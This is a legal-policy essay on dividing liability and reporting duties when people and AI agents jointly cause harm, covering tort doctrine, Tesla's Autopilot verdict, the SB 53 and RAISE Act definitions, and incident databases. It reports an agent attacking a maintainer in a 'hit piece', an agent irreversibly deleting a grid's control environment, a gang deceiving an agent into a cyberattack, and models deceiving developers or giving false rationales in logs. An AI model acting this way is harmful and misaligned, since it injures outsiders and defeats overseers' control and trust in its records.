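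The exact sequence of events need not be foreseeable either. In *Derdiarian v. Felix*, a driver who had knowingly skipped his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a construction site that the contractor had not properly secured. The car knocked a worker into a container of boiling liquid, and he caught fire. New York's highest court held that liability did not require anyone to anticipate the precise manner of the accident, and it left foreseeability to the jury. Both the driver and the contractor could be liable for the same burns.

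A superseding cause defense can still succeed when someone else takes over the danger and handles it badly. In *Braun v. New Hope Township*, a farmer broke a "road closed" sign with his tractor. The township found out and put the sign back, but it made the sign shorter and placed it at the side of the road instead of in the middle. An accident happened a month later, and the court held that the township's poor repair relieved the farmer of liability. A developer might make a similar argument if an electricity company discovered that its agent's approval prompt was faulty and replaced it with a worse one.

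### "A criminal user did it"

RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer for developers and policymakers, discusses third-party misuse and intervening agency as part of negligence law. On that approach, if a model helped a criminal, the developer's liability depends on its own conduct as well as the criminal's, even though the developer will want the court to treat the crime as the only relevant cause. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, likewise notes that developers may already be liable for physical harm if they were negligent in developing, storing or releasing their systems.

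A large AI company will usually struggle to argue that misuse was unforeseeable. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) observes that severe misuse is among the main risks that developers have publicly promised to reduce. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful hacking before the 2025 espionage campaign, so it could hardly claim that nobody expected hackers to try. The harder questions are whether the law required it to guard against this kind of crime, and whether it took reasonable care to do so.

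Courts have often limited the duty to guard against other people's crimes. The Restatement notes, for example, that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid driving licences. Judges worry that a broader duty would expose ordinary, useful businesses to a lawsuit whenever a customer behaves badly. Some courts still give criminal acts more weight than Kowert's general account of the modern rule suggests.

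Ramakrishnan's examples show why some limit makes sense. Suppose a beginner learns enough from an AI programming tutor to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. The tutor was a but-for cause of the theft, and its developer could have foreseen that some students would turn to crime. Still, it seems wrong to make the developer pay merely because its model taught well. The case would be different if criminals had stolen a model with dangerous hacking abilities that the developer had protected poorly, because better security is meant to prevent that kind of theft.

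Ramakrishnan thinks developers should sometimes be liable for misuse, and calls it indefensible to say they never should be, but he leaves the exact limits open. An investigator can make progress by naming a specific precaution, asking whether a reasonable developer would have taken it, and checking whether it would have stopped the crime. For example, a court can assess a claim that the developer ignored three alerts about an account, but a claim that it released a powerful model is harder to assess because the only precaution it implies is withholding the model from everyone. The same questions will arise in California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack on Hugging Face foreseeable.

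### "The machine did it"

Some commentators have suggested that a learning system's behaviour could be unpredictable enough to count as a superseding cause, which would free the developer from liability. One problem is that this would reward ignorance, since a company that tested its agent thoroughly would have a weaker defence than a competitor that released the same agent without testing it.

Kowert expects the defence to fail because, by the reasoning in *Derdiarian*, a developer that could foresee a certain kind of harm did not need to foresee exactly how its software would cause it. He thinks the intervening act will usually do no more than reduce the developer's share of the fault.

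California has barred the simplest version of the defence. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted as AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The rule therefore covers both the electricity company and the laboratory that built its agent.

*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had successfully used the defence that the bill addressed. It cited an attempt by Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly told a man that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him just over 800 Canadian dollars.

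Industry groups worried that the bill would prevent defendants from presenting any evidence about what an AI system had done. Amendments on 2 September 2025 clarified the point, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). The final law preserves:

- any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability;
- evidence about the comparative fault of any other person or entity.

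These exceptions leave defendants a lot of room to contest liability. The developer in the blackout could not defend itself by arguing that its agent acted autonomously, but it could still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the deletion, or that the engineer was mostly at fault for switching off the prompt. The foreseeability argument may rest on almost the same evidence as the barred defence. AB 316 also does not make negligence easier to prove, so an injured person in California still has to show that someone was careless.

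### How generally to describe the harm

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends heavily on how someone describes it. The lawyers in the blackout case could choose among these descriptions:

- An AI agent with broad permissions causes a serious accident.
- An agent working on a grid's software deletes something the grid needs.
- This agent responds to this fault by deleting the entire control environment, and the rebuild fails because one file is out of date.

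The plaintiffs will prefer the first description, which makes almost any harm foreseeable, and the developer will prefer the third, which makes almost none foreseeable. A sensible test is whether a careful person could have used the description to choose precautions. The second description passes because anyone who expected an agent to delete something important would restrict its permissions or keep a backup, even without knowing about the outdated file.

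Abungu finds that American states differ widely in how they treat foreseeability when deciding whether there was a duty:

- Courts in states such as Oregon in effect presume it.
- Courts in Iowa and Nebraska start from a similar presumption but allow policy reasons to defeat it.
- Courts in states such as New York look closely at the facts of each case, so a developer may win before trial by arguing that nobody could have predicted its agent's particular mistake.

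He proposes a three-part reform for cases where an autonomous agent causes personal injury and the victim sues the agent's developer. Courts would keep existing law where it already lets such plaintiffs proceed. Elsewhere, they would replace the detailed inquiry into duty with a general rule: developers should foresee that misuse, misalignment or malfunction of their agents may injure people. Courts that allow policy exceptions would reserve them for extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security. Juries would still examine the facts closely when deciding breach and proximate cause, so the developer could argue that it had taken reasonable care or that the particular injury was unforeseeable.

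In one of Abungu's examples, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. Under the most fact-specific approach, the developer might get the case dismissed by arguing that the error came from an unexpected interaction between its agent and the hospital's data. Under Abungu's rule, the family would only have to show that the death fell into one of the general categories, though they would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

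The proposal helps in mixed-causation cases because the duty is the same whether a malicious user or the agent's own behaviour caused the injury. The victim could get into court without first attributing the injury to a human or a machine. But much of the dispute would move to the later stage of proximate cause, where jurors could still hear the third description of the blackout and decide that it was a freak event. Abungu thinks juries already treat both sides fairly here, while Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar he discusses, wants courts to take a broader view of foreseeability at the proximate-cause stage as well.

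Abungu justifies the reform by arguing that developers choose to make systems unpredictable. They could use simpler models that people can understand, but they prefer complex ones that perform better, and they deliberately let agents decide how to reach a goal. But a simple model may be unable to do the job; a small decision tree, for example, cannot repair a grid's software. Even so, the developer chose to sell a system for that job, knowing that the results could not be fully predicted. That is a good reason to make the developer defend its precautions in court, but it is not enough to show that they were inadequate.

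### Tool use, joint planning and drift

Foreseeability gives courts no way to divide responsibility among several careless parties. Yao proposes dividing it by asking whether the harmful step followed from a plan that a person had authorised. His framework borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people make plans together. Yao thinks that AI agents only imitate shared planning, but do so well enough for users to trust them as partners, and that harm often occurs where the imitation breaks down.

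He distinguishes three kinds of interaction, one of which has two forms, and matches each with existing legal rules:

| Interaction | Who decides what | Legal rules | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | A person controls each step | Defective products and inadequate warnings | The developer pays if the tool was defective |
| Joint planning, with the AI following instructions | A person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | Independent contractors | The user is generally not liable for means they did not control or approve |
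| Joint planning, with a person following the AI | The AI gives advice and a person acts on it | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | Fault depends on whether the person could, and did, check the advice |
| Autonomous drift | The agent replaces the person's goal with another | "Frolic and detour", then strict product liability | The developer pays |

An employer who controls how an employee works is generally liable for the employee's torts. The independent-contractor rule generally exempts a client who hires a contractor to produce a result and leaves the method to the contractor. Yao compares a user who gives an AI agent a goal to such a client. Since the agent cannot pay damages, he would seek them from the developer or deployer that gave it dangerous abilities without adequate limits.

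Under the legal rule of "frolic and detour", an employer remains liable if a delivery driver makes a small detour, but not if the driver abandons the job for a substantial trip of their own, called a frolic. Yao regards a drifting agent as being on a frolic, so he would not hold its user liable. He would hold the developer strictly liable, meaning without proof of carelessness, for selling a system that could abandon its user's goal without checking.

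In the Davos case, paying for a sponsorship served the man's goal of getting into the event, so Yao classifies it as joint planning even though the man had not authorised the payment. The developer or deployer may be liable if the agent could commit money without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. If the man had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to spend his money, he would share the fault.

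A harder case arose in February 2026, when a volunteer software maintainer reported that an AI coding agent had published a "hit piece" about him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, submit fixes, respond to comments and write a blog, but reportedly gave it little guidance and did not read the post before publication. Yao divides the incident into stages. The operator's original instructions were joint planning, the decision to attack the maintainer moved towards drift, and the publication raised the question of why the system had not asked for approval. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer could still bear the main responsibility for letting the agent publish harmful claims without review.

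### Telling drift from delegation

Yao gives courts four questions to ask about a harmful step, using the agent's log:

1. Had a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Did the step fall within the agent's permissions?
4. Did the agent do something risky, such as an irreversible act or one that affected outsiders, without confirmation?

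The blackout is a fairly clear case of delegation, because the agent chose a terrible means to the engineer's goal. The engineer wanted the fault cleared, and deleting and rebuilding the control environment was a way to clear it. The agent had permission and made this irreversible change without asking.

The "hit piece" is harder to classify. It would be delegation if the agent had written in its log that public pressure might persuade the maintainer to accept its code, because the attack would then be a means to the operator's goal. Without such a reason in the log, the attack would look more like drift. The classification could thus depend on one sentence the agent happened to write, which might not accurately describe why it acted.

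This could also give developers a bad incentive. They face strict liability for drift but may be able to share liability with users for delegation, so they could benefit from training their agents to state a connection between every action and the user's goal, whether or not the connection is real. Yao recognises a related conflict of interest, since the companies most likely to be sued often control the logs. He wants courts to hold missing or selective records against whoever controlled them. That would help when entries have been deleted, but not when the log is complete and its plausible explanations may be false.

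The distinction between drift and delegation has a limited effect on liability. In both cases, the user is usually not liable for the agent's choice unless they controlled or approved it, and the developer's failure to require confirmation is important. A court can often begin with the fourth question, because logs are more reliable evidence of whether anyone approved a payment or a publication than of what the agent was trying to achieve.

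Yao would turn these ideas into a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. Agents would have to get confirmation before high-risk actions, show how uncertain their advice is, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. An informed user who switched off confirmations might bear more of the fault, but the developer would still need safeguards against serious harm to others. On this view, the engineer in the blackout and the developer of his agent could both be liable.

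The comparison with contractors has limits. People who hire contractors can be liable for choosing them carelessly or for giving them especially dangerous work, and an electricity company that deploys an autonomous agent on a grid may fall under one of these exceptions. Financial losses raise another difficulty because, as Ramakrishnan points out, negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely economic harm only in narrow circumstances. The man in the Davos case lost money but suffered no physical injury, so he might have no negligence claim against the developer even if its safeguards were poor. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested his framework against real court decisions.

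### Dividing fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal case in Florida, a jury divided fault between the driver of a partly automated car and its maker. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car drove through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

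In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent at fault and Tesla 33 percent. This method of dividing responsibility is called comparative fault. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, so Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million.

Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. Some other states use joint and several liability, under which the victims could have collected the full $129 million from Tesla, even with the same percentages of fault, and left Tesla to recover McGee's share from him.

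The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, against Tesla alone. That brought Tesla's total to about $243 million, roughly 74 percent of all damages awarded, although the jury assigned it only a third of the fault. Predicting how a verdict will affect a company's behaviour therefore requires looking at the damages it owes as well as its share of the fault.

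Tesla argued that McGee's recklessness was the sole cause of the crash. He was speeding and looking for his phone, with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. The plaintiffs agreed that he was careless but said Tesla was too. Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access roads, such as motorways, but let drivers use it elsewhere, and the plaintiffs said its marketing encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. If they are right, driver inattention was one of the risks that made Tesla's conduct careless, so McGee's inattention could not relieve the company of liability.

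The two sides also disagreed about how to apply a pretrial agreement that capped punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla applied the cap to its own share, which would limit the punitive award to about $128 million. The plaintiffs applied it to the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, leaving the $243 million award in place. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal.

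The jury's percentages divide the bill. They do not mean that McGee caused two thirds of the death.

### Which precautions each rule rewards

Legislators and courts can choose among several rules for when a company must pay. The choice affects which precautions the company has a financial reason to take.

| Rule | When the company pays | Precautions it rewards | Problem in mixed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
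| Negligence | When it failed to take reasonable care | Those a court would expect, such as approval prompts and monitoring for misuse | Companies have little reason to look for better precautions that nobody knows about |
| Vicarious liability | When its agent did something that would be a tort if an employee had done it | Choosing, restricting and supervising agents carefully | A criminal can use an agent whose own behaviour looks harmless |
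| Strict liability | When its system caused the harm, however careful it was | Anything that reduces expected harm, including research and limiting releases | Companies may withhold useful systems because criminals could misuse them |

Kowert uses Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, under which a person who skips a precaution is negligent if *B* < *PL*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose an approval prompt costs the electricity company $50,000 a year in delays and prevents a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a $200 million blackout. Then *PL* is $200,000, and leaving the prompt off is negligent. But the plaintiffs have to identify the precaution and prove that it was worth taking. A company may neglect a cheap improvement to its agent's training because no outsider would know it was possible.

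Strict liability avoids this problem because the company pays for the harm whether or not anyone can identify its mistake. It also gives the company a reason to use risky systems less often. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the developers of the most advanced AI should be treated much like people who use dynamite or keep tigers, who pay for the damage these cause even if they took care.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, largely because AI developers do not receive all the benefits of their systems. If they had to pay for every harm, they might withhold models that do much more good than harm, or make them refuse too many legitimate requests. Weil's answer is to subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help much, because a developer would still gain by blocking each particular use that might lead to a lawsuit. A subsidy for each useful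 ability would require officials to know far more than they are likely to.

A narrower form of strict liability could apply only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. This would avoid punishing the good programming tutor. But Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to apply such rules to sellers of dangerous items, as opposed to users, and that dangerous abilities would be hard to separate from ordinary ones. He would instead make negligence easier for plaintiffs to prove. If an AI system clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury could infer carelessness from that behaviour without further proof.

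Vicarious liability fits a deployer such as the electricity company better than a distant developer, because the deployer can restrict and supervise the agent's work. To decide whether the agent acted carelessly, a court would have to choose whether to compare it with a careful human engineer, an average AI agent or the best one available. A human standard would be too lenient for tasks that machines perform much more safely than people, and perhaps too strict for tasks that machines still perform badly.

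All of these rules can discourage companies from looking for problems, because a developer that investigates its model's dangerous behaviour may create documents that plaintiffs later use against it. This especially worries Ramakrishnan because society relies on developers to discover many of the risks. He therefore wants the government or independent experts to check developers' work before a disaster, in addition to any lawsuits afterwards.

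### Losses too large to pay

Damages influence a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer has assets of $2 billion, and its system has a 0.2 percent chance each year of causing a $50 billion catastrophe. A precaution costing $3 million a year would halve that chance. The developer should take it, because it would save society an expected $50 million a year. But it would reduce the developer's own expected losses from damages by only $2 million a year, so liability alone gives it too little reason to pay for the precaution.

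Under strict liability, however, the developer can lose no more than its $2 billion. The precaution reduces the developer's expected payments from $4 million to $2 million a year. Since the precaution costs $3 million and saves $2 million, a developer concerned only with money will not take it.

Negligence can work better here. If the precaution counts as reasonable care, a developer that takes it pays no damages, so it has a reason to spend the $3 million to save the full $4 million. Ramakrishnan also thinks that negligence probably gives companies better incentives than strict liability when they might go bankrupt. But the advantage would shrink if a careless developer could use the but-for test to show that the catastrophe would have happened anyway. If the precaution cost $5 million, neither rule would persuade the developer to take it, although its benefit to society would still be ten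 times its cost.

Higher damages for smaller accidents might help somewhat. In an economic model of AI-powered products, Chen et al. found that making companies pay more than the harm done when losses are ordinary can discourage them from giving products too much autonomy. But for extreme risks, they found that liability could not produce the best result when research was aimed at reducing those risks, and that regulation could do better.

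Insurance can make more money available to victims. The Institute for Law and AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares compulsory AI insurance with compulsory car insurance, which guarantees at least some compensation. An insurer might also charge less for an agent that keeps good records and asks before doing anything irreversible. But no ordinary policy covers an unlimited loss, and compensation cannot help people who have died. For the largest catastrophes, a regulator has to require the precautions in advance.

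## How statutes and incident databases sort mixed cases

A developer usually has to decide whether to report an AI disaster long before a court divides the liability for it. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require companies that train frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models, to report to the state. The European Union's AI Act also has a reporting rule. Researchers then sort whatever becomes public into databases. Mixed cases fit poorly into most of the categories that these laws and databases use.

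A hypothetical attack can test the legal definitions. A criminal gang uses an AI agent to break into a freight company and destroy its records, causing $1.2 billion of damage but no injuries. The gang tells the agent that this is an authorised security test, much as the spies did in the 2025 espionage campaign. Over two weeks, the gang makes four decisions: it chooses the company, approves the break-in, approves the use of stolen passwords and orders the deletion. The agent makes all the other decisions and carries out the attack.

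### New York's original text

AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the Act as the legislature passed it in 2025. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property. A large developer's model had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm in one of two ways:

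- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by acting "with no meaningful human intervention" and doing something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it.

The weapons provision had no condition about autonomy. If the gang had made four similar decisions while an agent designed a pathogen, and 100 people had died, the gang's share of the work would not have mattered, whereas it could decide the case for the freight attack.

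The developer could argue that each of the four decisions was a meaningful intervention, because each could have ended the attack. A regulator could point out that the list of crimes included aiding and abetting. A model can aid a crime only if someone else commits it, so the drafters apparently thought the autonomy provision could cover a model's conduct even when a human criminal was involved.

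The Act also covered harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor". It attributed such harm to the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Courts treat superseding causes similarly. But the clause is in tension with the autonomy provision, because if the gang "inflicted" the harm, it is hard to say that the agent acted without meaningful human intervention. The clause works best when a person releases a weapon that a model helped to design.

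Developers also had to report "safety incidents" within 72 hours. These included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and unauthorised use of a model. Neither had to cause deaths or damage, but each had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The freight attack would probably have been reportable as unauthorised use, although a developer might have argued that a paying customer who breaks the rules is still an authorised user. Because one category covered machine behaviour and the other covered human behaviour, a mixed case had a good chance of fitting at least one.

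### California's definitions

California took a different approach in SB 53, enacted in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

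- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A developer has to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

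- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

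The developer must file the report within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

### What survived the 2026 amendment

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace all of its text with California's. She and the legislature compromised: she signed the original bill and they agreed to amend it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), repeals the original article and adopts California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. It became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026), and the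 new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Test of autonomy | No meaningful human intervention | No meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Autonomous conduct covered | Any crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft |
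| Harm by an intervening person | Counts if three conditions hold | No special rule |
| Unauthorised use of a model | Reportable if it shows increased risk | Not a category |
| Developer may blame another "person, entity, or factor" | Yes | Yes |
| Time to report | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |

The amended Act keeps the autonomy test in an altered form, and the longer phrase gives developers more ways to argue that an incident falls outside the test. For example, a criminal who watches an agent without interfering has not intervened, but has arguably exercised oversight.

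Developers also kept their freedom to blame others. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (2025) credit the governor with letting companies distinguish what they controlled from what third parties did, but the bill already had such a clause when it reached her. The word "factor" in that clause is broad enough that a developer could try blaming the model's own behaviour, an argument that California's AB 316 bars. The New York clause only keeps the Act from preventing such arguments, so a court could still reject them.

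### Whether the freight attack falls between the categories

The freight attack caused no injuries, and the agent did not deceive its developer, so the attack is reportable under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act only as harm from a catastrophic risk. The $1.2 billion of damage is enough if it consists of destroyed records, since both laws count intangible property, but lost sales might not count.

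The attack did not involve any of the listed kinds of weapon, so the developer would next consider the autonomy provision. Its wording can be read in at least two ways.

On a narrow reading, the attack isn't covered. The phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" suggests that any one of the three excludes an attack, and the gang decided whom to attack and when to go further. Legislators also put no autonomy condition in the weapons provision, so they knew how to cover attacks directed by people.

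On a broad reading, the relevant conduct is the thousands of commands that the agent ran unchecked. Four approvals, perhaps given in a few minutes each, may not be meaningful supervision of those commands. It would also be strange if a criminal's careful supervision relieved the developer of a duty to report. People usually want human oversight of AI because it prevents harm, but the gang's oversight helped cause harm.

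California's legislature gave the broad reading some support by finding that catastrophic risks may come from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", including AI-enabled hacking. New York's amendment omits those words from an otherwise very similar finding. Judges in the two states could therefore interpret the same definition differently.

The evasion provision is a poor fallback. It covers a model that evades the control of its developer "or" its user. The agent obeyed the gang, so it did not evade its user. It did break the developer's rules, but only because the gang had lied to it. A regulator could argue that the model still escaped the developer's control, and the developer could reply that the gang did the evading. If courts accept that reply and also read the autonomy provision narrowly, so that it excludes attacks people direct this closely, neither provision will cover a billion-dollar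 cyberattack.

The developer has to make the first decision about how to classify the attack. Its records might show that the gang gave approvals, but not how carefully anyone read the agent's output before approving, so the legal classification may depend on facts that only the criminals know. A sensible amendment would make any cyberattack above the damage threshold reportable if a frontier model materially contributed to it, however many decisions humans made.

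### The European rule

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition does not depend on how much people intervened. The freight attack probably qualifies as serious harm to property. A developer could still argue that there was no "incident or malfunctioning" because the system worked as its user directed. But the word "incident" would add little if it covered only malfunctions, and "indirectly" suggests that harm can pass through another person's decisions.

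The Act's detailed reporting deadlines apply to providers of high-risk systems, which include safety components in electricity supply but not normally general coding agents. Under a political agreement of May 2026, the high-risk rules are to apply from December 2027. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must separately report serious incidents without undue delay.

| Law | Time to report | Does the freight attack qualify? |
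|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | 72 hours | Probably, as unauthorised use that shows increased risk |
| RAISE Act as amended | 72 hours | Only on a broad reading |
| SB 53 | 15 days | Only on a broad reading |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | Probably |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Usually 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and for infrastructure | Probably not, because the agent is not a high-risk system |

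It would have been even harder to apply SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act to the 2025 espionage campaign, because nobody has shown that the campaign caused deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Under the RAISE Act's original text, New York regulators would have been much more likely to hear about such a campaign.

The blackout raises a different problem because neither state defines loss of control, though both count it when it causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. The agent stayed within its permissions and pursued the engineer's goal, which suggests that nobody lost control of it. But the approval prompt was off, so nobody was in a position to stop the deletion.

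If more than 50 people died, the autonomy provision might also apply, but only if a person who did the same deletion would have committed one of the listed crimes. In New York, recklessly injuring someone can be assault. California defines assault as an attempt to commit a violent injury, which does not describe a botched repair. So the same blackout could fall under the autonomy provision in New York but not in California.

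### The MIT taxonomy and its totals

Public databases have no legal thresholds, so they can include much smaller events. The best known is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which collects reports from the press and the public and gives each event a number. One of the taxonomies it uses comes from the AI Risk Repository at MIT. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, describe how they gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and classified each by its cause. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* gives the current definitions:

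| Field | Options |
|---|---|
| Entity | A decision or action by an AI system; a decision or action by humans; another reason, or ambiguous |
| Intent | An expected outcome of pursuing a goal; an unexpected outcome; not clearly specified |
| Timing | Before deployment; after training and deployment; not clearly specified |

The AI Incident Database's entity field directly attributes incidents to humans or machines, because the database defines the entity as whatever is "presented as the main cause" of the risk. Almost none of the 988 classified incidents are in the residual categories.

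| Field | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: AI | 699 | 71% |
| Entity: human | 281 | 28% |
| Entity: other | 8 | 1% |
| Intent: unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| Intent: intentional | 416 | 42% |
| Intent: other | 12 | 1% |

By contrast, an earlier edition of the repository attributed 41 percent of the risks in the research literature to AI, 39 percent to humans and 20 percent to other or ambiguous causes. Part of this difference is surely real, since a framework may describe a danger in general terms while a news story describes one event. But it is hard to believe that the main cause was ambiguous in only eight of 988 incidents.

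The counts also show that the entity and intent fields can refer to different actors. There are 416 intentional incidents, but only 289 incidents have "human" or "other" as the entity, so at least 127 must be both intentional and mainly caused by AI. These may include cases in which an AI system pursued a goal, as well as scams in which a person intended the harm and software produced the fake video. The fields do not distinguish between these cases because "intentional" does not specify whose goal it was.

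MIT's AI Incident Tracker applies the same taxonomy to a growing set of AIID reports. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* listed 51 percent of incidents as intentional, compared with 42 percent on the AIID's own page. It counted 426 incidents, or 35 percent, under malicious actors, which implies a total of about 1,200. If that total included the 988 incidents with their labels unchanged, roughly nine in ten of the added incidents would have to be intentional. This is possible, because reports of deepfake scams were growing quickly, but a change in how the software classified incidents could also explain some of the difference. The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, and about half are still coded as intentional.

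The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* also found that the share of incidents attributed to humans had risen every year since 2021. But 329 of the 426 malicious-actor incidents were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, such as fake investment advertisements. These incidents are poor evidence about who or what would cause a blackout, so the rise is a weak reason for legislators to concentrate on bad users when they write policy to prevent catastrophes.

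### Who does the coding

Large language models assign these labels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presented the labeling tool as a proof of concept, and the company Arcola AI now runs it for the tracker.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with human experts. Two reviewers independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on consensus labels. For ordered scales, the study used a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The reviewers' agreement was only 0.31 on severity of harm and 0.56 on risk level under the EU AI Act. On the causal taxonomy, every model agreed with the consensus clearly more often than the reviewers had agreed with each other.

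The causal agreement score is weaker support for the human and AI totals than it seems, because it combines entity, intent and timing. Timing is easy to agree on, since about 97 percent of incidents in the AIID's count happened after deployment. If two coders rate ten cases and agree on timing in all ten, on intent in eight and on entity in six, their combined agreement is 24 out of 30, or 80 percent, even though they disagree about the main cause in four cases.

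Comparing models with the consensus, but reviewers with each other, also favours the models. If two reviewers agree on six of ten cases and the consensus sides with each of them on two of the other four, each reviewer matches the consensus on eight. A model that matches it on seven would score higher than the reviewers' agreement with each other, but lower than either reviewer's agreement with the consensus.

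The most consistent model, Opus 4.6, gave the same answer on 94 percent of repeated classifications on average, and the least consistent, Haiku 4.5, on 69 percent. MIT's researchers acknowledge that ten incidents is a small sample and plan a larger study. That study should report agreement on the entity field separately and include enough mixed cases to measure it.

### CSET, GMF and the OECD monitor

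Two other taxonomies in the AIID do not name a main culprit. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University designed one to classify harms. It separates tangible harms, such as injury, from intangible ones and records details such as the sector involved. As of 2024, it covered 214 incidents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). An analyst could use it to find blackouts but not to learn what caused them.

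The other is Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), which Pittaras and McGregor introduced in 2022 to analyse causes. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* gives its main fields as the AI system's known goal, technology and technical failure. GMF suits the agent's part in the blackout, since an engineer could record why the agent chose to rebuild the control environment. It suits the freight attack less well, because the agent did what the gang wanted. There may be no technical failure to enter unless the coder counts the developer's failure to detect the lie.

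The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, uses news articles to monitor AI incidents and hazards. Software groups articles about the same event and labels the event an incident if harm has happened or a hazard if harm might happen. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that when articles point to different labels, the event gets the most common one. A language model then fills in details such as the type of harm and who suffered it.

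Some entries also have an autonomy level. The OECD monitor classified harm to teenagers from Meta's recommendation systems as "human-out-of-the-loop" and a deepfake of a Greek singer in hospital as "human-in-the-loop". A single level can't fully describe the freight attack, in which people chose the target and the agent chose nearly everything else.

The monitor has no field for the main cause, but each entry includes a short machine-written explanation of why the event qualifies. For the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the explanations changed as the news did:

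- On 20 July, before OpenAI had said that its models were responsible, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) blamed "malfunction or misuse".
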